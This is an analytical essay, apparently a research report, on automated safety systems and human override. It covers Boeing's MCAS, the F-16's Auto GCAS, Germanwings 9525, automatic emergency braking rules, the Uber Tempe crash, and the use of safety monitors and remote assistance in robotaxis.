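Boeing tested its assumption about pilots' reactions in a simulator, but left out most of what made the real failure confusing. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the test pilots felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. They did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this, so the column did not shake and the pilots saw no conflicting airspeed or altitude readings. On the real flights, the pilots faced these problems first, and MCAS acted only later, when the flaps were up. None of the three crews reacted as Boeing had assumed, and the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses.

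The four-second figure also had little evidence to support it. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times. Accident records suggested that pilots might take much longer.

Boeing had its own warning in a 2012 simulator session. One test pilot, helped by a colleague, dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic because he could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating on the assumption that some pilots would be too slow. Internal documents repeated the ten-second result six times between 2015 and 2018, according to the House committee, but Boeing kept the milder rating.

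Two test pilots are too few to show how often airline crews would react slowly, and the test involved a tightening turn rather than an ordinary climb. But the argument depended on almost every crew reacting quickly, and one of the first two test pilots reacted slowly.

### What pilots and regulators did not know

Awareness was the weakest of the three conditions for a working override. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed, but the official who handled the request did not know about the redesign. Congressional investigators could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

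Most pilots first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash, although Boeing had described an earlier version to Southwest Airlines in 2014. On more than 80% of the MAX fleet, a software error had also disabled an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing knew this by August 2017 and kept delivering aircraft. The alert would have pointed to the faulty sensor, but not to MCAS as the function moving the tail.

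The House committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the ten-second test, and no rule required it to. The committee also found a 2013 Boeing plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing trim system, because a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing replied that it had told the FAA many times that MCAS could now act at low speed, and that FAA staff had watched it do so in test flights. These accounts are compatible, since the international panel found that information about MCAS had reached separate FAA groups in fragments and that Boeing had not updated some of the formal safety documents.

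People inside Boeing also had only partial knowledge of MCAS. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect it. In June 2016 another wrote, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately if its data were faulty. A third did not regard repeated activation as a safety problem, except that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". The MAX's chief project engineer later told investigators that when he approved MCAS he had not known that it used one sensor, that it could act repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

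Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its language is often harsh. On these points, though, it relies mainly on Boeing's own emails, documents and interviews.

### Boeing's account and the dispute over the crews

Boeing told the committee that its engineers and pilots had considered repeated MCAS activation caused by a bad sensor and had decided that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques. The chief project engineer still maintained in 2020 that the company had followed its process and that the aircraft was safe as designed. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, had been more forthcoming at a 2019 hearing, where he said that the aircraft had dived when "MCAS wasn't trimmed out, as we assumed it would be", and agreed that MCAS had contributed to the Lion Air crash.

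Some critics put more weight on the pilots. William Langewiesche blamed a decline in basic airmanship in a *New York Times* article discussed in Fear of Landing's *NTSB Summary* (2019). Indonesian investigators criticised the aircraft's design and the lack of information for crews, as The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reported. Their list of contributing factors, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, also includes the Lion Air crew's weak manual flying, checklist work and communication, problems that had already appeared in training.

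After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described repeated nose-down trim and told pilots to leave the cut-out switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew had this guidance, which the Lion Air crew had lacked. They used the switches but later turned the power back on, and they did not control their speed. Ethiopia's investigators nevertheless gave MCAS and its false sensor data as the probable cause. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, objected that the report had left out their comments, and each published its own comments separately, which Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* calls highly unusual. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, the errors the NTSB identified in the report all tended to shift blame onto Boeing and away from the airline, its pilots and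 the airport authority.

The crew's mistakes contributed to the crash, especially the high speed, which made the trim wheel harder to turn, but they do not justify Boeing's safety assessment. The captain had more than 8,000 flying hours, and the first officer had 361. Airlines routinely pair pilots of unequal experience, and a safety assessment has to cover such crews even when they perform poorly. Restoring the power was also less reckless than it may seem, because the crew had tried the approved alternative and could not move the wheel.

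### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months while Boeing changed MCAS. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the column alone.

Comparing the two sensors mostly removes the need for an override. A computer can easily detect a disagreement of 20° or 59°, so with this check MCAS should not have activated at all in either accident. The comparison improves the crew's awareness less, because a bad sensor can still shake the column and corrupt the airspeed display. Boeing also promised to describe MCAS in the manuals, which addresses awareness more directly. Comparing two sensors also cannot catch a fault that affects both in the same way, like the lightning strike that welded two vanes in place in the case Rogers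 described.

The single activation gives the crew time because the problem no longer grows while they think. Under the old design, a crew still working through its checklists could face another 2.5° of movement every 15 to 20 seconds.

Because the redesign limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, a pilot who pulls back on the column when the nose drops can keep control without diagnosing the problem or knowing that MCAS exists. Boeing's original assessment assumed that the column alone would be enough, and the redesign is meant to make that true.

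None of these changes makes the trim wheel easier to turn at high speed. If a stabiliser ran away for some other reason, the crew would still need to act early.

The NTSB was also concerned about other aircraft, because their manufacturers had been free to make the same assumptions about pilots. It recommended that the FAA require every maker of US-certified airliners to reconsider those assumptions, accounting for all the alerts a failure might set off. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing how pilots respond. In 2002, fifteen years before the MAX entered service, a joint study by the FAA and industry had pointed out the lack of such methods.

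## Systems built to overrule the pilot or driver

MCAS took control from pilots who were flying normally. US Air Force F-16s have a system that takes control only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Air Force credits it with saving 12 pilots. This system is the strongest example for the view that a machine should sometimes overrule a person.

Pilots and drivers sometimes need protection from their own action or inaction. A pilot who has fainted cannot use an override, and one who wants to crash could use it to do so. A pilot or driver who is mistaken or distracted might not use it because they do not know that anything is wrong.

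### The F-16's automatic pull-up

A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a tight, high-speed turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's account of its automatic ground collision avoidance system, calls crashing an undamaged aircraft into the ground the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes.

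Older systems sounded a warning and left the pilot to act. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011), Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues argued that any further large fall in accidents would require a system that flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment. The system does nothing until that path no longer clears the ground by a set margin, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.

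The formula used earlier for Airbus's load limit shows roughly how late the automatic system can act. An F-16 diving at 45° and 200 m/s (about 390 knots) loses about 300 m in a 5 g pull-up, ignoring the time needed to roll upright and build up the load. Before the pull-up, it descends 141 m every second. A warning that gives the pilot 2 seconds to react would therefore have to sound about 280 m above the height at which the automatic system must act.

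Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that intervened at the warning height would keep interrupting them. A test pilot who worked on Auto GCAS told Aviation Today in 2018 that extensive testing had pointed to a threshold of about 1.5 seconds. The designers assumed that a conscious, oriented pilot would have reacted by then. The system first saved an aircraft in 2014, during a steep dive to strafe a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it acted split seconds before the aircraft would have hit the ground.

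The designers ranked three rules:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Prevent the collision.

The order matters when the rules conflict. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* gives the example of an aircraft whose software cannot verify its orientation sensor readings. Auto GCAS then switches itself off, because a pull-up based on a wrong reading could fly the aircraft into the ground. The original MCAS had no such safeguard. The second rule is why the system waits to act, and Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. Putting prevention last means some avoidable crashes still happen, but pilots would probably switch off a system that often interfered with their flying.

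The pilot can also override Auto GCAS, as Defence Blog notes. A pilot who can see that the system is wrong can therefore stop it. The override reduces safety only slightly, because an unconscious pilot will not use it and a disoriented one has a second or two at most. Auto GCAS thus has less authority than Airbus's hard limits.

The research laboratory counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin counts one more of each. These counts depend on judging what would have happened without the system, but some cases leave little doubt. In May 2016 a trainee lost consciousness during a training flight and the aircraft recovered itself, as Thuloweit describes in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes of this type, which would prevent about 74% of F-16 deaths. This estimate comes from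 a developer of the system, and the counts of saves leave out any unnecessary pull-ups. In 2016 the test squadron was still checking fixes for problems found in service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### Germanwings 9525

Auto GCAS lets the pilot override it, which is safe as long as the pilot wants to live. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf deliberately crashed it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French investigators' final report, reconstructs the flight to the second.

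The captain left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 ft. Twenty-nine seconds later, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude to 100 ft, the lowest value the A320 accepts. The engines went to idle and the autopilot flew the aircraft down for ten minutes, mostly at about 3,500 ft a minute. The co-pilot also raised the target speed to the maximum operating speed, and the aircraft settled just below that speed. The Airbus hard limits did not stop him, because a controlled descent into a mountain can stay within the flight envelope. The ground-proximity warning sounded for the last 25 seconds.

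The captain had the skill and the motive to save the aircraft, but he could not get into the cockpit. A crew member outside could request entry with a keypad code, which sounded a buzzer inside. An emergency code, meant for when the pilots had collapsed, would unlock the door after 15 seconds unless someone in the cockpit responded. The person inside could refuse entry by moving a switch to LOCK, which also disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could renew the lock without limit. The cockpit recorder picked up one ordinary request, then knocking, and finally violent blows on the door, which was built to resist bullets and forced entry.

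Regulators had required such doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they assumed the threat would come from the cabin. Letting the captain overrule the co-pilot would have saved this flight, but it would also have let an incoherent captain back into the cockpit of a JetBlue flight in 2012. He had left the cockpit after he began behaving incoherently. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain, and passengers restrained the JetBlue captain after he tried to use his code to return.

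The BEA considered fingerprint locks, and keys that a pilot could take when leaving the cockpit. It recommended no change to the doors, because it judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater danger. European regulators had advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. The BEA thought this would make suicide harder but not impossible, since pilots had crashed airliners with a colleague beside them. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain flew an ATR 42 into the ground while his co-pilot tried to stop him.

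### Would a computer have stopped him?

A computer that the co-pilot could not overrule would probably have prevented the crash, which killed everyone on board. The aircraft's warning system had detected the terrain, and by the same formula, levelling off at 2 g from that rate of descent would have taken only about 16 m of height. The aircraft would then have had to climb over the mountains ahead, but the warning came 25 seconds before impact.

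After pulling the aircraft up, Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot, who in this case would still have been alone behind a locked door. The delay might have broken his resolve or given the captain more time, but the pilot could also have tried again or shut down the engines, as happened in the EgyptAir crash of 1999. To stop a determined pilot, the computer would have to keep control, choose an airport and land there, which is much harder than a last-second pull-up.

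Even that computer might miss a deliberate crash during landing, when the aircraft is supposed to be near the ground. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain pushed the nose down at 164 ft on the final approach and crashed 510 m short of the runway. To prevent this, a computer would have to distinguish a deliberate dive from a clumsy landing within seconds.

A system that can overrule the pilot would also bring new risks. A wrong terrain map or false sensor data, as on Qantas 72, could cause a manoeuvre that nobody could stop. The computer might also resist a forced landing in a field or on a river, because the pilot is flying towards the ground away from an airport. Anyone who managed to tamper with the software could take control of the aircraft, and the crew would be unable to regain it.

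Removing the override would save lives only if fatal computer interventions that an override would have prevented occurred less than once in roughly 180 million flights. An overridable system would already prevent most accidental crashes into terrain, so the main benefit of removing the override would be to stop deliberate ones. The BEA's list of earlier crashes, with Germanwings added, contains six cases since 1980 in which a pilot deliberately crashed a plane carrying passengers or may have done so, which is about one every six years. At about 30 million flights a year, that is one in 180 million flights. This estimate assumes that the crashes are equally deadly and that the computer stops every deliberate one. The second assumption favors removing the override.

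An automatic pull-up with an override is easier to defend. After the Germanwings crash, Norris reported in *Ground Collision* that NASA thought, with some cautions, that the fighter system could be adapted for airliners. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, also argues that the idea deserves serious consideration. But in 2018 Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no plans for such a system in the near future.

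The BEA focused on stopping an unfit pilot from boarding. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment, but neither the doctors nor the co-pilot told the airline or the authorities. Aviation medicine commonly accepts a 1% annual risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, on the assumption that the other pilot can take over. The BEA pointed out that this assumption fails when the illness leads to a deliberate act. It suggested a target of 0.01% or lower for such disorders but doubted that doctors could reach it.

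### Emergency braking without an off switch

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked or has braked too lightly. Almost everyone who buys a new car uses it, and few of them have any training in how it works.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out the amended US federal rule, Standard 127. The rule requires automatic emergency braking to work at speeds up to about 90 mph when there is a vehicle ahead and 45 mph when there is a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 62 mph, the car must avoid contact. It must also pass two tests for false activation and warn the driver if the braking system malfunctions.

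Manufacturers may not fit a control whose sole purpose is to switch off automatic emergency braking. They asked NHTSA to allow one, but it refused, saying the rule already addressed their concerns. The system may deactivate itself in certain situations, and SEMA, a trade association for vehicle modifiers, notes a narrow exception for law enforcement. The ban doesn't cover controls with other uses, such as the accelerator, and in many current cars a driver can cancel the braking by pressing it hard or steering sharply. The ban mainly prevents drivers from turning the system off in advance and forgetting about it. Companies can also remove the protection, as Uber did by disabling the factory-fitted emergency braking in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

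NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The industry's main objection is that it demands too much at high speed. A simple calculation supports part of this. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, with a braking deceleration *a*, must start braking at least

*t* = *v* / (2*a*)

seconds before it would reach the obstacle. With *a* at 8 m/s², that is 0.7 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h. Swerving 2 m sideways takes about 0.9 seconds at either speed, if the tyres provide 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. At 40 km/h, the system can wait until it is too late to swerve. At 80 km/h, it has to brake half a second before that, when an alert driver may still be planning to steer around the obstacle. More of its interventions will then be unnecessary.

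False braking can itself be dangerous. *NHTSA*, a report in the truckers' magazine Land Line, describes 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks braking with no obstacle in the road, some of them stopping completely in a travel lane. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2023, which is still active. Standard 127 doesn't cover heavy trucks, which behave differently from cars, so the complaints illustrate the danger but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in cars.

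On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main compliance deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* calls this an extension, but the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the proposal. The announced changes would not restore the off switch. NHTSA is asking for data on false braking, and says that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light in preliminary tests.

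The agency had been more optimistic two years earlier. It cited insurance industry tests at 70 km/h in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target on every run rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. The findings are compatible because stopping from 100 km/h takes about twice the distance of stopping from 70 km/h, and darkness makes detection harder.

Carmakers sued over the rule in January 2025. The court put the case on hold at the government's request, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). Safety campaigners quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called delaying the rule unnecessary, and especially confusing when the government was speeding up the deployment of driverless vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

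### Why a narrow intervention needs less proof

Suppose that a system intervenes, and that without it the person would have crashed in a fraction *q* of those cases. Let *s* be the chance that the intervention prevents such a crash, and *h* the chance that an unnecessary intervention causes one. If the crashes are equally bad, the system reduces harm when

*qs* > (1 − *q*)*h*.

Waiting until the last moment raises *q*, because most people who were going to react have already done so. If *q* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.8, the system does more good than harm however dangerous its unnecessary interventions are. If *q* is only 0.001, with the same *s*, *h* has to be below about 1 in 1,250 for that to be true. But waiting too long lowers *s*, because there is less room left to recover. Auto GCAS manages this trade-off well because an F-16 can pull up very hard, whereas a car at motorway speed is less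 able to avoid a crash at the last moment.

MCAS was also meant for a narrow purpose, but a single bad sensor could trigger it when the pilots were in no danger, so *q* was zero. Besides giving such a system a narrow purpose, engineers have to test its trigger, including with faulty inputs, and limit what the system can do when it is wrong. With those precautions, there is a good case for letting a machine overrule a person for a few seconds, and sometimes for denying the person an off switch.

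Unlike an emergency system, a computer with general control also acts in ordinary moments that a person would have handled safely. Its errors therefore have to be extremely rare per decision, and a few rescues cannot show that they are. Vimal (2026) reported that in June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for hand- and foot-operated brakes in vehicles built only for driverless use. The safety record of emergency braking is weak evidence that such a vehicle would be safe, because that record comes from cars in which a driver did the rest of the driving.

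## The Uber crash in Tempe: a person as the last safeguard

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo XC90. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could override the system immediately by braking, steering or accelerating. Uber relied on her to catch the system's mistakes, but she was looking down until about a second before the impact.

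### The last six seconds

The final report from federal investigators at the NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), combines the car's data with video of the driver. Lidar, which appears in the table below, measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 44 | Vasquez looks down |
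| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar detects her; now an unknown object, assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle |
| 3.8–2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, soon expected to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
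| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| about 1 | 43 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ends; an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39 | Vasquez begins to steer left |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | Vasquez brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it did not register her steady movement across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers for this situation with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers.

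Uber's engineers deliberately delayed braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software waited one second. During that time it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the driver could take over. The software did not alert her when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

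### Who had time to stop the car

The car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, when the software recognised the emergency. At Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², it needed about 27 m to stop. By the formula used earlier for automatic emergency braking, it had to start braking at least 19.3 / (2 × 7) ≈ 1.4 seconds before impact. The software recognised the emergency 0.2 seconds after that point.

The limit on how quickly the braking could build up made this worse. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which moves the deadline earlier, to about 2 seconds before impact. If only the one-second delay had been removed, with both braking limits still in force, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph.

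A person could brake harder than Uber's limit allowed. Police tests found that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², which reduces the stopping distance to 21 m and means braking has to start at least 1.1 seconds before impact. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard, decide what to do and reach the brake, she has to see it at least 2.6 seconds before impact, or 2.9 seconds at Uber's braking limit.

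NTSB investigators found that there was a clear line of sight to Herzberg from 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was 350 ft away. A driver rounding the bend at that point might not have looked towards her, but the road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, just after she entered the lane next to the car's. Even then, an attentive driver would have had about a second to spare. The NTSB similarly concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start responding.

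This depends on how well a driver could see in the dark. The car's video shows Herzberg only about 2 seconds before impact, which would have left half a second for braking after a normal reaction. But investigators who visited the site at the same hour found much better visibility than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer who was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look saw a colleague in dark clothes from 637 ft. Sheila Polk, the county prosecutor who first reviewed the case, also thought the video was probably misleading and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen (Polk, 2019).

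Vasquez began to steer about a second after looking up, so slow reflexes were not the problem. She had also responded promptly earlier in the trip, taking manual control 3 seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging. One routine takeover is weak evidence of how she would respond in an emergency. But even at that pace, she would have needed an alert about 4 seconds before impact to stop in time, and she got one only 0.2 seconds before.

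### How Uber removed the other safeguards

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 cases the car avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo stood to benefit from this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, in Britain, recreated the crash on a track with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle,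 and found that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber resolved the technical conflict with Volvo's braking system before it resumed testing nine months after the crash. It changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command would take priority, and the Volvo system now stayed on during tests. Uber also dropped the one-second delay and allowed its own software to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a crash.

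Uber had also removed a human safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The second employee mainly took notes, but could also have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

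If one person misses a hazard with probability *p* and a second independently misses it with probability *q*, both miss it with probability *pq*. Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Two people who each independently missed a third of hazards would both miss about one in nine. Colleagues in the same car are not independent, since they can distract each other, but having a colleague present also makes it harder to watch television while working.

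### Automation complacency

Automation complacency means monitoring an automatic system less closely than the job requires, usually because the system seldom fails. Bainbridge expected this decline in monitoring among operators whose equipment had worked well for a long time. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation accidents. In this research, people were worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely failed, and complacency was lower when the task was simple. The NTSB gives no figures for these effects, so its account cannot show how often a safety driver will miss a hazard.

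Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the automated system driving. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel more than 500 m.

Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had started the show before leaving the depot and knew that Uber banned phone use, so complacency setting in during a dull drive does not fully explain her inattention. Complacency better explains why watching a show in a moving car could have come to seem safe.

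Other drivers besides Vasquez had also broken Uber's phone policy. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 safety drivers violating it, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The true number was probably higher, because Uber seldom reviewed video from its driver-facing cameras, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

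After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. In the Tempe crash, a chime set to sound after 3 seconds would have gone off about 3 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, just early enough for a driver with a normal reaction time to stop. With a 4-second setting, the driver could have slowed the car but not stopped it in time.

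The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### Who took the blame

Elish (2019) discusses the Tempe crash in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for the system's failure and protecting the reputation of the technology. The blame is misplaced because the operator had only limited control over what the system did.

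Elish's main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose overdoses came to be blamed on the software instead of the technicians. The overdoses became widely known only after months of inquiry. She expects a moral crumple zone to form soon after a highly publicised accident. Her article is about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, although she argues that these perceptions can influence the law.

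The early response in Tempe fits her account. Within days, the police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The prosecutions followed the same pattern. The case went to Polk's office in neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa County had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber (Jones Day, 2019). In March 2019 Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and returned the case to Maricopa County.

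Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment. The Superior Court of Arizona in Maricopa County put her on supervised probation for three years (*Sentencing Order*, 2023).

At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. According to Newsday (2023), the defence argued that Uber shared the blame because it had left her without a second employee. Her lawyers also said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB had concluded that she was looking at her personal phone.

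Elish's idea explains the unequal outcome, but it is weaker as a defense of Vasquez. She had a working override, a clear duty to watch the road and enough time to act. She had more control than the Lion Air pilots had over MCAS, which nobody had told them about. The law journal article discusses whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly, but an attentive driver would not have had to, because Herzberg was visible for several seconds.

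Uber could probably also have prevented the death by keeping the Volvo's automatic braking on or by enforcing its own phone policy. Its managers made those decisions in advance, with time to think, and the company knew that some of its drivers used their phones. This does not prove that Uber committed a crime. Polk gave no reasons for clearing the company, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence was weak, the law did not cover Uber's conduct, or the prosecutors focused too much on the person in the car.

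Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, 12News reported, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state. The crash also damaged confidence in the technology and slowed other companies down. Although only the driver faced criminal charges, blaming her did not protect the technology as fully as Elish's metaphor suggests.

### People who still supervise in late 2026

Tesla has been removing staff from its robotaxis, at different speeds in different states. When the service opened in Austin in June 2025, an employee called a safety monitor rode in the passenger seat, with no steering wheel or pedals. Klender (2026), in *Tesla launches public Robotaxi rides in Austin with no Safety Monitor*, reported the first public rides without a monitor in January 2026. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, reported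 that staff followed at least some of those cars in a separate vehicle. From there, they could watch for trouble but could not reach the robotaxi's brakes.

By August, Tesla's Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (Teslarati, 2026) reports that the company's Model Y robotaxis in Dallas have run around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat since 11 November. Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas that month, though some may not have been carrying passengers.

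About half were Cybercabs, two-seat cars built without a steering wheel or pedals. They began carrying the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Nobody inside a Cybercab can take over the driving, so there is no driver who could stop paying attention, as Vasquez did, or step in to prevent a crash. Any human help with the driving has to come from remote staff.

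Elsewhere, Tesla still uses people as safeguards. Every car in its California ride-hailing service has a human safety driver, and the state regulates the service like a chauffeured limousine company, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). Near Detroit, human drivers are testing about two dozen Cybercabs fitted with temporary steering wheels, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads* (2026).

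Ordinary Tesla owners do a task similar to the one for which Uber gave Vasquez three weeks of training. When they use the company's consumer system, called Full Self-Driving in the United States, they must remain attentive and are fully responsible, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026).

The software has also changed how often these drivers have to act. Hurd describes a recent version that tries to recover from errors that would previously have made it return control to the driver immediately. On a drive from Los Angeles to New York with no human takeover, it encountered two such errors and recovered from both. These recoveries spare the driver sudden handovers but also give them less reason to keep watching.

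## The San Francisco power cut: remote help at its limits

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the area. Some stopped at dark junctions and waited for a remote worker to confirm that they could go. Unlike the car in Tempe, they had no safety driver on board who could take over. Human control depended mainly on a small pool of remote staff, and that evening the cars sent requests faster than the staff could answer them.

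### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Waymo's cars stop at a dead signal and take turns with other traffic, as at a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its service and was still using them with a much larger fleet. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo did not say how many of those crossings a worker had confirmed, so the figure does not show how well the software would have managed alone.

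Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote help rose well above normal and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were. Some cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

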